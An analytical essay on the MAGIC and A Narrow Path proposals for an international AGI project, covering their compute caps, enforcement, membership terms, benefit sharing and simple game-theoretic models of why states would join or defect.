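# The MAGIC and A Narrow Path proposals for an international AGI project and their terms for sharing its benefits

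## What the two proposals would build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many researchers fear that these companies will succeed before anyone knows how to control such systems, partly because a developer that slows down to work on safety falls behind its competitors. Two proposals, published a year apart, would address this danger by creating an international body to do the most advanced AI work on behalf of its member states, under a treaty that restricts such work everywhere else.

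The earlier proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a short paper that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published on 13 October 2023. Hausenloy was then at UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore, Miotti at the AI company Conjecture, and Dennis at Princeton University. ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded and directs, published the later proposal, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits it to Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), an account of a webinar on the plan, names Miotti as its lead author.

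Under each proposal, states that join its treaty are signatories and all others are non-signatories. The moratorium is the signatories' ban on advanced AI development outside the authorised body. Both plans define advanced AI mainly by compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Training compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP). A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute that anyone outside the authorised body may use to train one system. The treaty has to prevent rival projects, in which a state or company tries to build advanced AI outside that body, and defection, in which a signatory breaks or leaves the agreement. One incentive against both is benefit sharing, which means giving other states part of what advanced AI yields, in the form of knowledge, access to systems or money.

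### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues argue for MAGIC on the grounds that testing a model after training, as some 2023 proposals suggested, comes too late, since a system may gain dangerous abilities during training. They point out that regulators of biological weapons do not wait for someone to engineer the weapon. In their view, oversight would have to begin earlier and run constantly, with a way to abort training when warning signs appear. They conclude that one facility must have a monopoly and that everyone else must stop. This last step seems the weakest, because companies could instead submit to inspection before and during training. *Taking control*, a policy paper published the same month (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), leaves room for some companies to do so.

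The MAGIC paper describes its proposed institution as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusivity means that only MAGIC could train models above a set amount of compute, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested threshold. Narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before. The paper compares the arrangement with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The comparison is loose because ITER is too expensive and complex for any single country to replicate, whereas the paper cites an estimate that perhaps thirty actors could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. Governments would have to enforce MAGIC's legal monopoly against organisations capable of breaking it.

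MAGIC would make its models safe before making them more capable. Developers do not understand the internal computations of today's "black-box" models, and some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used them. MAGIC would start from the largest models of 2023, around the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and redesign them to be easier to interpret and to confine within known limits. Its first goal would be a provably safe model that matches existing capabilities. It would then increase capabilities slowly. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

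Hausenloy and colleagues mention two candidate designs. Cognitive emulation seeks predictable limits by mimicking human-like processes, and the open agency model separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. They admit that neither could compete with a black-box system that has more compute. This is a large part of the reason for the moratorium, since the unsafe design wins in an open race.

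The paper gives a different sequence when it discusses benefits. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, and move on to general-purpose systems only if the work so far looked safe enough. The two sequences do not quite fit together, because GPT-4 is already a general-purpose model. Perhaps the laboratory would study general models but release only narrow results, though the paper does not say so.

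Security would match that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC's sensitive systems would have no link to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as the maximum penalty. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The MAGIC proposal says the site should be neutral and suggests Singapore as an example because it has good relations with both the United States and China. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside that project passed on bomb designs while it was still running. The proposal concedes that one closed laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many diverse groups would, and it would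 accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated sites, at some loss of security and control.

"Collective" refers to the treaty, which the United States and China might champion with an initial coalition. Every other country could join, and signatories would share the benefits. The moratorium would have broad participation, but only a small group would take part in the most sensitive research.

Hausenloy and colleagues present their design as one possible scenario, and say they do not address whether such a regime is politically feasible or what laws would enforce a ban on large training runs. They sketch only a possible beginning, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria that lead to a treaty.

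### The exemption for one laboratory

An obvious objection is that a treaty does not make a laboratory competent. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, MAGIC's staff would not know either, and a loss of control in Singapore would be as bad as one in California. Much of the support for this objection comes from Miotti and Wasil themselves. Arguing against voluntary safety policies at AI companies, they write that the safeguards for AGI-like systems do not exist, and they add later that experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. Both remarks apply to an international laboratory as much as to a private one.

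MAGIC tries to limit the danger through the order of its work. The first stage aims only at capabilities that the world already has, so it should add little danger. The moratorium lets the laboratory halt without a competitor catching up, and the laboratory must halt if it cannot prove safety.

This answers the part of the objection that concerns racing, but it does much less to answer the technical part. Everything after the first stage depends on what counts as proof, and Hausenloy and colleagues say that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures and see only a theoretical possibility of building systems with clear limits. They also describe how careful research could backfire. If MAGIC learned to get the same performance out of a smaller black box, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. They therefore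 want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries, but the knowledge could still leak, even if the laboratory later stopped.

*Taking control* would let MAGIC develop powerful systems once its own researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that they can do so safely. The researchers would then be judging the project on which their careers depend, and the leaders would be under pressure to show results to the states that had given up their own programmes. A fixed ceiling would remove some of this discretion. Before he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, Bilge proposed a treaty with a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and, as Scholefield and colleagues report, a further threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above which development would be prohibited unconditionally. Such a ceiling would hold back safe systems along with unsafe ones, and better algorithms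 would weaken it over time. Unlike the stop rule in *Taking control*, though, it would bind the laboratory without anyone having to judge the laboratory's own evidence.

### MAGIC as regulator

Miotti and Akash Wasil, who also worked at ControlAI, wrote *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to hold. In that paper, MAGIC is still the world's only AGI project, now labelled "CERN for AI", but it also has the powers of a regulator. It would set the compute cap and revise it as algorithms improved. It would also set a lower limit, called the danger threshold. Companies could train systems between the threshold and the cap if they convinced a national regulator, certified by MAGIC, that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Work below the danger threshold would remain outside MAGIC's remit.

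MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti and Wasil call a kill switch, an arrangement between governments, developers and data centre owners for halting a training run or withdrawing a deployed model. It would need a way to detect trouble, an alarm that reaches the right officials, and the ability to make the developer or compute provider stop. Regulators would hold regular drills. In one example, they would simulate discovering a prompting technique that lets ChatGPT users commit dangerous cyberattacks, and have OpenAI take the service down for a few minutes.

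Putting these jobs in one organisation creates a conflict of interest that the earlier paper had largely avoided by saying so little about enforcement. The body with a monopoly on advanced AI would also set the cap on everyone else's development, and a low cap would protect its position as well as the public. The timetable was also very optimistic. Miotti and Wasil envisaged countries receiving a draft treaty at a second summit, six months after the British one, and most major AI powers signing it within a year, but no such treaty followed.

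### The phases of A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing it on the rest. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, individual countries pass laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or rogue development. Phase 2, Flourishing, builds the science for transformative AI under human control.

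Miotti explained the 20 years in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The plan forecasts superintelligence in three to fifteen years if nobody intervenes. He said that governments are slow, new international bodies and new sciences take a long time to build, and plans usually overrun. He also called the number a forcing function because it makes the planners ask whether the whole package would hold for that long, when they might otherwise settle for measures that help a little. Other AI development would continue throughout, and Miotti expected it to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence.

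Phase 0 combines compute limits with other restrictions. Developers may not build AIs that improve other AIs, or AIs that can break out of the environment they run in. Before deploying a system, they must also be able to state what it will be unable to do in areas of concern such as biological weapons. For instance, a regulator might be satisfied about a model's limits in chemistry if its training included no chemical data. A licensing regime also limits general capability, mainly through compute. As a backstop, it compares systems with human remote workers and would treat any system that outperformed them as having crossed a compute threshold, even if its training had used less compute.

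The rule against AIs improving AIs drew the sharpest exchange among readers of the plan's online summary. One reader thought it would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. The authors answered that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. The reader replied that this definition still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The reader is right about the definition, but the rule restricts what such systems may be used for and does not ban them. The main burden would fall on AI companies. Miotti acknowledged in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using current models to speed up work on the next ones. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

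Miotti described two institutions for Phase 1. The International AI Safety Commission would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would monitor stocks of compute, check that each country has a licensing regime and enforces the safety conditions, and allow countries to verify one another's compliance, but it would not develop AI.

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which Miotti likened to CERN, would carry out development. It would take on some of the riskiest and potentially most beneficial work, beyond what private companies may do, with security comparable to that of a national defence programme. It would share results with signatories once it had proven them safe. Some results might go only to governments, because even an obedient system can be misused. For example, a more powerful AlphaFold for chemistry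 and biology could help someone design a new pathogen.

Miotti presented the two institutions as complements. The Commission would stop states from going ahead alone, and GUARD would give them a way to develop AI together, so that competitive pressure did not build until someone created superintelligence by accident or on purpose. *Taking control* would have the laboratory monitor everyone else, whereas this plan gives that job to the Commission. The value of this separation would depend on whether the Commission could also inspect GUARD and halt its work. One reader of the summary suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions as companies do. That might win over the industry, but it would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry, which could weaken the separation.

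Phase 2 of A Narrow Path would begin with research on how to measure intelligence. Miotti compared the present state of AI with the study of heat before thermometers. Developers can see that more compute gives a stronger model, but they cannot predict which abilities it will have. With a science of measurement, engineers could design systems whose limits they know beforehand, as bridge builders calculate how much load a bridge can carry.

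### From monopoly to prohibition

The laboratory became less central to Miotti's proposals over this year. The MAGIC paper proposes a moratorium so that one institution can develop advanced AI without competitors, and it sets no upper limit on what that institution may eventually build. *A Narrow Path* puts the ban on superintelligence first and introduces the laboratory in Phase 1, partly to make the ban easier to bear. In the Future of Life Institute interview of October 2024, Miotti said that GUARD aims to build powerful transformative AI that serves as a tool, which he distinguished from superintelligence.

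This partly answers the objection to exempting one laboratory, since GUARD would be exempt from the limits on companies but would not be licensed to build superintelligence. However, it would have to stay below a threshold that nobody can yet locate. The mature science of measurement that might locate it is planned for Phase 2, after GUARD has opened. Until then, the Commission would have to rely on compute and on comparisons with human workers.

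ControlAI's later Direct Institutional Plan turned to persuading lawmakers and officials directly, and in June 2026 Miotti called for a treaty banning superintelligence. Such a treaty is compatible with a joint laboratory, since GUARD was also meant to stay short of superintelligence, but a state could accept the ban without committing to any shared project.

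## Who may join and what each state is promised

Hausenloy and colleagues want almost every country to observe the MAGIC treaty's moratorium but only a small group to do the most advanced research. A state could therefore sign the treaty without ever sending a scientist to the laboratory. For most governments, membership would mean a duty to stop large training runs at home and a claim on whatever the laboratory produces.

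### Membership of MAGIC

The founders of MAGIC, with the United States and China as possible champions, would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation take part. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that open membership would spread scientific gains equitably among nations and make the moratorium effective, since a company could otherwise train a large model in any country outside the treaty.

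The proposals do not explain what would make the commitment to admit every state credible. The treaty would grow out of national moratoria in a few leading countries, so the founders would probably settle its terms before most applicants could take part. They could easily promise at that stage to admit everyone, then later attach conditions that some applicants could not meet. A clause in the founding treaty admitting any state that enforces the moratorium would be harder to withdraw.

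It is doubtful that the United States and China would work together. Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that a joint US-China project to build large computing clusters and train frontier models on the path to AGI is "neither feasible nor desirable". MAGIC would become roughly that kind of project. Wood, in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), insists that an agreement must include both countries, because leaving out either would restart the race. Both could be right if the two countries observed a moratorium but only one took part in the laboratory. However, the government excluded from the laboratory would have little reason to sign unless its share of the benefits were very large.

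Smaller states would join partly for influence. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a developing country can do little on its own to restrain a global technology company, although it may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. They argue that such a country could help steer development as a member of MAGIC. Miotti and Wasil likewise promise the world "democratic oversight" of powerful systems. They propose that world leaders and AI experts decide when development may go ahead, but they do not specify which leaders or how a small state could overrule a large one.

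### Inclusion and security

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may conflict directly with security. Ideally, they would have the laboratory recruit from the whole world, but they accept that the danger of misuse may force it to be more selective. Recruiting from more countries gives more governments the chance to press their citizens for secrets, but any country left out has grounds to suspect that the laboratory serves those included.

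The selection process would consider a candidate's expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, "as possible", international representation. The words "as possible" suggest that representation would give way when the criteria conflict, which would happen often. The people who know how to train the largest models mostly work for a few companies, and many own shares in them. Someone would also have to run the security checks, and a government that vouches for its own citizens may want one of them to be an informant.

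Having a citizen in the laboratory might do little for a government. Miotti and Wasil would have MAGIC hire talented researchers from around the world as employees, with no duty to represent their countries. Under the secrecy rules of the 2023 design, a Kenyan scientist would work in a closed compartment and could go to prison for telling her government what she had seen. Kenya might trust the laboratory more because she worked there, but it would learn nothing about the research.

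Hausenloy and colleagues reply that economic benefits and greater global safety would still give states strong incentives to join, even without access to the research. A moratorium that prevents a catastrophe also protects the states outside it, so safety is a weak reason to join once enough others have, and much depends on the economic benefits.

### What signatories would receive

The abstract of the MAGIC paper promises "benefits distributed equitably among signatories". The paper later describes MAGIC as an effort for humanity's benefit, but the signatories would represent all of humanity only if every state joined.

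MAGIC would share scientific results first, such as an extension of what AlphaFold can do, a cure for cancer and advances in longevity. It would check that each result posed no safety risk before releasing it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect equal distribution to be easy at this stage, because giving information to one more country costs little or nothing.

If MAGIC went on to build general-purpose systems that it could control, they could automate a large fraction of paid work. If member states deployed these systems, the profits would "necessitate equitable economic distribution". The proposal does not explain how the money would reach the other members. The companies and governments that used the systems would receive it first, and a country with many data centres and office jobs would probably earn more, and sooner, than one that depends on farming, so someone would have to collect part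 of the gains and pass it on.

Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to do this but give no formula for the shares. Suppose 100 signatories had $1 trillion to divide. Equal shares per state would give each $10 billion, or about $1 million for every inhabitant of Tuvalu and $7 for every inhabitant of India. Equal shares per person would send the largest sums to India and China. If the treaty instead compensated each state for the AI development it had given up, most of the money would go to the United States and China. One could defend any of these rules as equitable. A poor country with no AI industry would receive little under the last rule, so it could not tell from the proposal how much it would gain by signing.

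The proposal also lacks a voting rule for choosing among such formulas. Giving each state one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, would let small states outvote the countries that supplied most of the chips and money. Basing votes mainly on economic size, as the International Monetary Fund does, would leave small states nearly as dependent on the founders as they now are on the companies.

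There is also no set date for states to receive their share of the benefits. MAGIC must stop building whenever it cannot prove safety, and the stop has no time limit. A state would give up large training runs on joining, but it might wait decades for its share of the gains from general systems or never receive it.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing, which they say let developing countries obtain and produce medicines developed in richer ones. The precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because TRIPS requires most of its members to grant patents on medicines, and poorer countries rely on exceptions that let a government license a local producer without the patent holder's consent. Six years after the agreement took effect, its members had to issue a declaration at Doha to confirm that governments could use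 those exceptions. MAGIC's promise is loosely worded and would invite similar disputes.

States outside the treaty would have an open invitation to join but no share in the benefits. Signatories would also impose export controls on AI chips. Non-signatories might still gain through trade. They could buy a drug that MAGIC had discovered, or cheap goods from automated factories in member states, but only on the sellers' terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread of resources through markets from deliberate mechanisms such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

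### The terms of A Narrow Path

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* presents the benefits of AI as belonging to humanity as a whole. It describes a future with almost limitless energy and an end to disease and extreme poverty. The summary contains no rule on which states may join, how they would vote or how they would divide the gains.

The summary of A Narrow Path calls for a coordinated response, which suggests a wide membership, but it names no founding states. Phase 1 guards against "rogue development by state and non-state actors", so the summary treats states outside the agreement as a possible danger. It offers them no separate terms.

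Miotti states more definitely that GUARD would share proven-safe results with signatories. This promise resembles the first stage of MAGIC's benefits, and it too applies only to signatories. Some results might go only to governments, so a member state could receive something that its companies and universities were not allowed to use.

The two plans differ more over money. MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced general systems, so its members could in principle charge for their use and divide the proceeds. Under A Narrow Path, licensed companies would keep developing AI below the legal limits, and Miotti expects this AI to automate most labour. Most of the new wealth would then arise outside GUARD, and the countries that tax those companies would collect much of the public share. Even a generous rule for sharing GUARD's results would not cover this wealth.

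Wood, who supports the restrictions in Phase 0 but writes on his own behalf rather than ControlAI's, proposes a remedy. International mechanisms would guarantee countries that give up some of their AI ambitions a substantive share of what "passive" AI produces. He uses "passive" for systems that stay short of superintelligence. The guarantee would cover the companies' gains as well as GUARD's, and the governments that host the companies would have to agree to pay. Because Wood ties the share to what a country gives up, it is unclear what a country with no AI ambitions would receive.

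### Knowledge, access and money

Claire Dennis, the former US diplomat who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, later returned to benefit sharing at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, examines three methods. A country could share resources such as computing power and data, give others access to AI systems, or transfer part of the income from AI. The best method depends on the purpose, and Dennis and colleagues note that the US government might support benefit sharing to further its own economic and security interests. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses the same three categories and acknowledges that it remains unclear how to carry out benefit sharing, despite many calls for it.

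Neither MAGIC nor GUARD could hand out much computing power, because the treaties restrict it. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an optional "compute bank", through which users elsewhere could run work on MAGIC's machines while MAGIC monitored them. Otherwise, the two plans can offer knowledge, access and money.

Hausenloy and colleagues count the low cost of sharing knowledge as an incentive to join MAGIC, but it also weakens that incentive, since MAGIC could hardly give a discovery to a hundred members without the rest of the world learning it. If MAGIC published the formula of a cancer drug, for example, chemists in every country could read it. Signatories could keep the formula secret or refuse to license it to outsiders, but secrecy would be difficult once hospitals in many countries were using the drug, and a non-signatory could ignore the patent. Either policy would also deny treatment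 to patients because of what their governments had decided. Clinical trials, factories and clinics would still be expensive, however, and members could receive help with those that outsiders did not.

When vetting its research, MAGIC would tend to release findings that would barely help a rival build AGI, such as a cure for cancer, and hold back those that could help a lot, such as a method for getting the same performance from a smaller model. Signatories would then receive mainly the kind of knowledge that outsiders could obtain anyway.

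Access to an AI system is easier to reserve for members than a published result is, because users send their questions to a data centre whose operator can refuse or cut off anyone. Each answer uses computing power, so sharing access also costs more, and members would compete for capacity when it ran short.

Members would also worry about the operator's power to cut off a user. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security institute RUSI, warns that a small number of actors increasingly decide on national security grounds who may use frontier models, when and on what terms. A signatory that had given up its own large models would depend on such decisions unless the treaty gave it a right to access that the state hosting the computers could not suspend.

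Access can also help a rival catch up through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer does not need the stronger model's internal parameters, so it can copy abilities from even a well-guarded laboratory without breaking in. In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and further US accusations against Chinese companies followed in 2026.

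Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A MAGIC signatory with generous access could use distillation to prepare a programme of its own, and a non-signatory might do the same through an account in a member state. Imitating a model can take much less compute than training the original did, so the copy might fit under the compute cap. MAGIC could limit the number of questions, restrict their subjects or watch for suspicious patterns. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers monitored access to the most advanced private models as something the US government could offer other states to secure agreements. The drawback for those states is that the operator could see what their ministries were asking.

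Money is the easiest benefit to limit to members, and the payer can stop paying a member that breaks the rules. Paying it reveals no technical secrets, although a government could spend it on chips and engineers for a rival project. Money is also the costliest benefit to share, because each dollar that one signatory receives is a dollar that another goes without, whereas a discovery can go to one more country without loss to the others. The states that earned the most would have to keep paying after seeing how large the sums were.

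The Windfall Clause deals with part of this problem because companies would make the pledge before anyone knew which of them would earn the profits. Signatories could likewise fix a percentage in the founding treaty. They would have to do it then because MAGIC's economic gains come last in its sequence, and by that point the states that deployed its systems would know how much a generous formula would cost them.

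## How the terms are meant to stop rival projects

A guaranteed share of the benefits gives a state a reason to stay in the agreement, but it does not prevent anyone from training a large model. To prevent that, Hausenloy and colleagues rely on control over chips. They argue that inspectors can find chips more easily than data or algorithms, and that AI of any design needs computing power.

### The compute cap and its enforcement

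Each country that signed the MAGIC treaty would order the cloud companies on its territory, which rent out computing power, to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues say this requires no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That may be true for start-ups that rent their chips, but Google and Microsoft train their own models as well as renting out computing power, so they would be policing themselves. A defence ministry with its own data centre would not need a cloud company, so the order would not affect it.

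Signatories would therefore have to verify one another's enforcement. The MAGIC paper compares this to proposals for an international agency that inspects hardware, enters data centres or tests finished models, but it does not choose a procedure. Under the draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, each state would report the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips and accept checks thorough enough to reveal undeclared sites. States would also report suspected development of dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so the Council would probably not act on a report against either. The draft's article on enforcement sets no penalty for a breach.

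The MAGIC paper, by Hausenloy and colleagues, proposes that members refuse to export AI chips, the designs for them and the equipment for making them to non-signatories and to signatories in breach. A state under these controls could keep using the chips it had, but it would struggle to replace them. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100, and nobody tracked where the chips went, so members would also build a "chip directory" to help monitor the supply. The paper proposes no stronger penalty than the export controls, whereas the draft agreement in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) also allows military strikes as a last resort.

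Export controls could work because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A later report, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, argues that this concentration also makes it feasible to verify who has how much compute.

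A handful of governments would control the penalty, which is losing access to advanced AI chips. They could cut off Brazil, which could do little in return. If the United States broke the agreement, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to act against an ally. China would also be difficult to pressure, because the United States has restricted sales of these chips to it since 2022 and it already bears part of the penalty for staying out. An offer to lift those restrictions might influence China more than a threat to extend them.

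### How far the cap would have to fall

An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a thousand of them would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about seven hours. The cap would therefore restrict many universities and medium-sized companies as well as the leading laboratories. It is also well below the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, since the research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

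Miotti puts the lower limit, the danger threshold, at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single chip would pass in 29 days.

Both limits would have to fall as developers learned to get the same performance from less compute. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer would need 1/27 of the compute after three years. The cap would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 37 chips could reach in 29 days.

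Tripling each year is close to the measured rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 per year and 23 over three years. The halving time could be from five to fourteen months, so the three-year factor could be between 6 and about 150. At the upper end, one server with eight chips would reach the cap in less than a month. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 fits the trend. It outperformed the original GPT-4, and its published size and training data imply that it was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

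Hausenloy and colleagues expect this problem and would lower the cap over time. Miotti's draft provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. Each reduction would outlaw previously legal work, so members with AI companies would have a reason to resist it. Wood is more hopeful that a pause could last, partly because narrow AI systems might improve monitoring at least as fast as training methods improve. Better monitoring would help inspectors find large clusters, but it would help much less if a dangerous training run needed only a few servers.

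A higher cap would be easier to police. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human gives an example with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach. It adds a limit on how fast anyone may run a model, because a developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each one. But a higher cap would let companies legally build far more capable systems than MAGIC's cap would.

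### Penalties under A Narrow Path

The penalties in A Narrow Path fall mainly on companies. Wood lists separate licences for training, compute and applications. National regulators could halt a training run, revoke a licence permanently or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' work.

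*A Narrow Path* relies on the Commission's checks and the offer of a place in GUARD to restrain governments, because no regulator can dissolve a state. Its executive summary promises an oversight system "that does not collapse over time" but lists no penalties for a government that leaves. The plan also rejects unilateral imposition, which limits how hard members could press a non-member. Wood, by contrast, expects the most powerful countries to prevent states that have not signed from breaching the agreement's terms.

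### How large a share would a state demand?

A small model gives a rough idea of what each state would want in return for joining. The numbers are illustrative. Let B be the total benefits of advanced AI, s the share that a signatory receives, p the state's chance of winning the race alone, and c the penalty for staying out. The state joins if

sB ≥ pB − c, or equivalently s ≥ p − c/B.

If the total benefit B is 100 and the expected penalties c are 5, a state with a 2% chance of winning expects to gain 2 from racing and lose 5 in penalties, so it would join even without a share of the benefits. A state with a 40% chance expects a net gain of 35 from racing, so it would need 35% of the total to join.

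This is awkward for a treaty that promises equitable distribution. If 100 signatories shared the benefits equally, each would get 1%, which is enough to dissuade only states whose chance of winning is 6% or less. The coalition would have to give the leading states much more, but would not need to give most of the others anything.

The states' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%, so in this model some division always satisfies every state, as long as they agree on the chances. But they may well disagree. If the United States and China each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, each would demand a 55% share, and no division could satisfy both.

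So far the model leaves out the danger that motivates the treaty. Suppose that if the state stays out, the race goes ahead and has a probability q of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe destroys the benefits and costs the state a further L. The state now joins if

s ≥ (1 − q)p − (c + qL)/B.

The table gives the share that a state would demand, again with B = 100 and c = 5.

| Chance of winning alone | No risk of catastrophe | 20% risk, benefits lost | 20% risk, benefits lost and further damage of 100 |
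|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 7% |

Fear of catastrophe could therefore do more than any realistic payment to persuade a leading state to join, but only if the state believes that MAGIC is safer than the race. If MAGIC had the same 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as the race, the leading state's demand would go back up to about 34%.

### RAND's model of the race

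A similar trade-off appears in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It models two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by K, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

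Let W be the winner's payoff and R the runner-up's. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(W − R) on average but loses K. If the gain is larger than K, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If K is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will lose K anyway and does not want to fall behind as well.

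Abraham and colleagues do not model benefit sharing, but it would narrow the gap between W and R. Suppose the winner gets 100, the runner-up gets 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating then gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16, so restraint is stable only if K exceeds 16. If the winner had to give the runner-up 20, the payoffs would be 80 and 40. The gap would fall to 40, and K would only have to exceed 8.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. In Aguirre's example, the United States makes a milder threat. It pauses large training runs but warns other countries that it may resume them if they do not take similar steps. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in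 any given round and when restraint brings higher returns than racing in the meantime. They add that punishment works only if each country can detect that the other has cheated.

The results suggest that an agreement would be under the most strain as AGI approached, when one round of cheating might decide the outcome and leave no time to punish it. But the model fits MAGIC only loosely, because it assumes that the cautious path also leads to AGI and that both countries have the same prospects and view of the risks.

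### Payment after the sacrifice

The joining model treats the promised share as certain, but MAGIC's large economic gains would come last. By then, a signatory's researchers would have taken other jobs and its chips would be obsolete. A state that had a 40% chance of winning alone when it joined might have a 5% chance fifteen years later. If the members renegotiated then, the same formula would give it nothing, because the coalition would no longer need it to refrain from competing. The state could rely only on the treaty's wording and the other members' goodwill.

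Miotti's draft treaty has the same imbalance. It would require states to prohibit systems above the cap, but only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures for distributing benefits.

A government that foresaw this would want safeguards. The members could pay instalments from the start, or they could spread MAGIC's hardware over several countries so that no single host could keep the output. A state might also keep a team of researchers and some chips in reserve, under inspection. But a state can take early payments and then leave, and a reserve programme shortens the time it would need to build a rival project.

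### China's incentives

A signatory's bargaining position could also improve after it joined. If its chip industry kept growing, its chance of winning alone would rise and export controls would hurt it less. In the joining model, a state with p = 0.2 and c = 5 accepts a 15% share. If p later rose to 0.3 and c fell to 1, it would need 29% to stay.

One critic of A Narrow Path, who tested the plan against Chinese politics, considers this the biggest challenge for an ambitious treaty. China still struggles to make cutting-edge chips at scale, so it has reason to comply to keep its access to foreign markets, but less so as it becomes self-sufficient. The critic says that the United States is already in this position, and that A Narrow Path addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, after countries have set up the system that defection would destroy.

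The critic also doubts that the rules would work inside China. A Narrow Path relies on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", but Chinese regulators answer to the Party and enforce existing AI rules unevenly, through campaigns. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, might shield a successful AI company from inspection. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Companies anywhere might also look for ways around a limit that counts only training compute.

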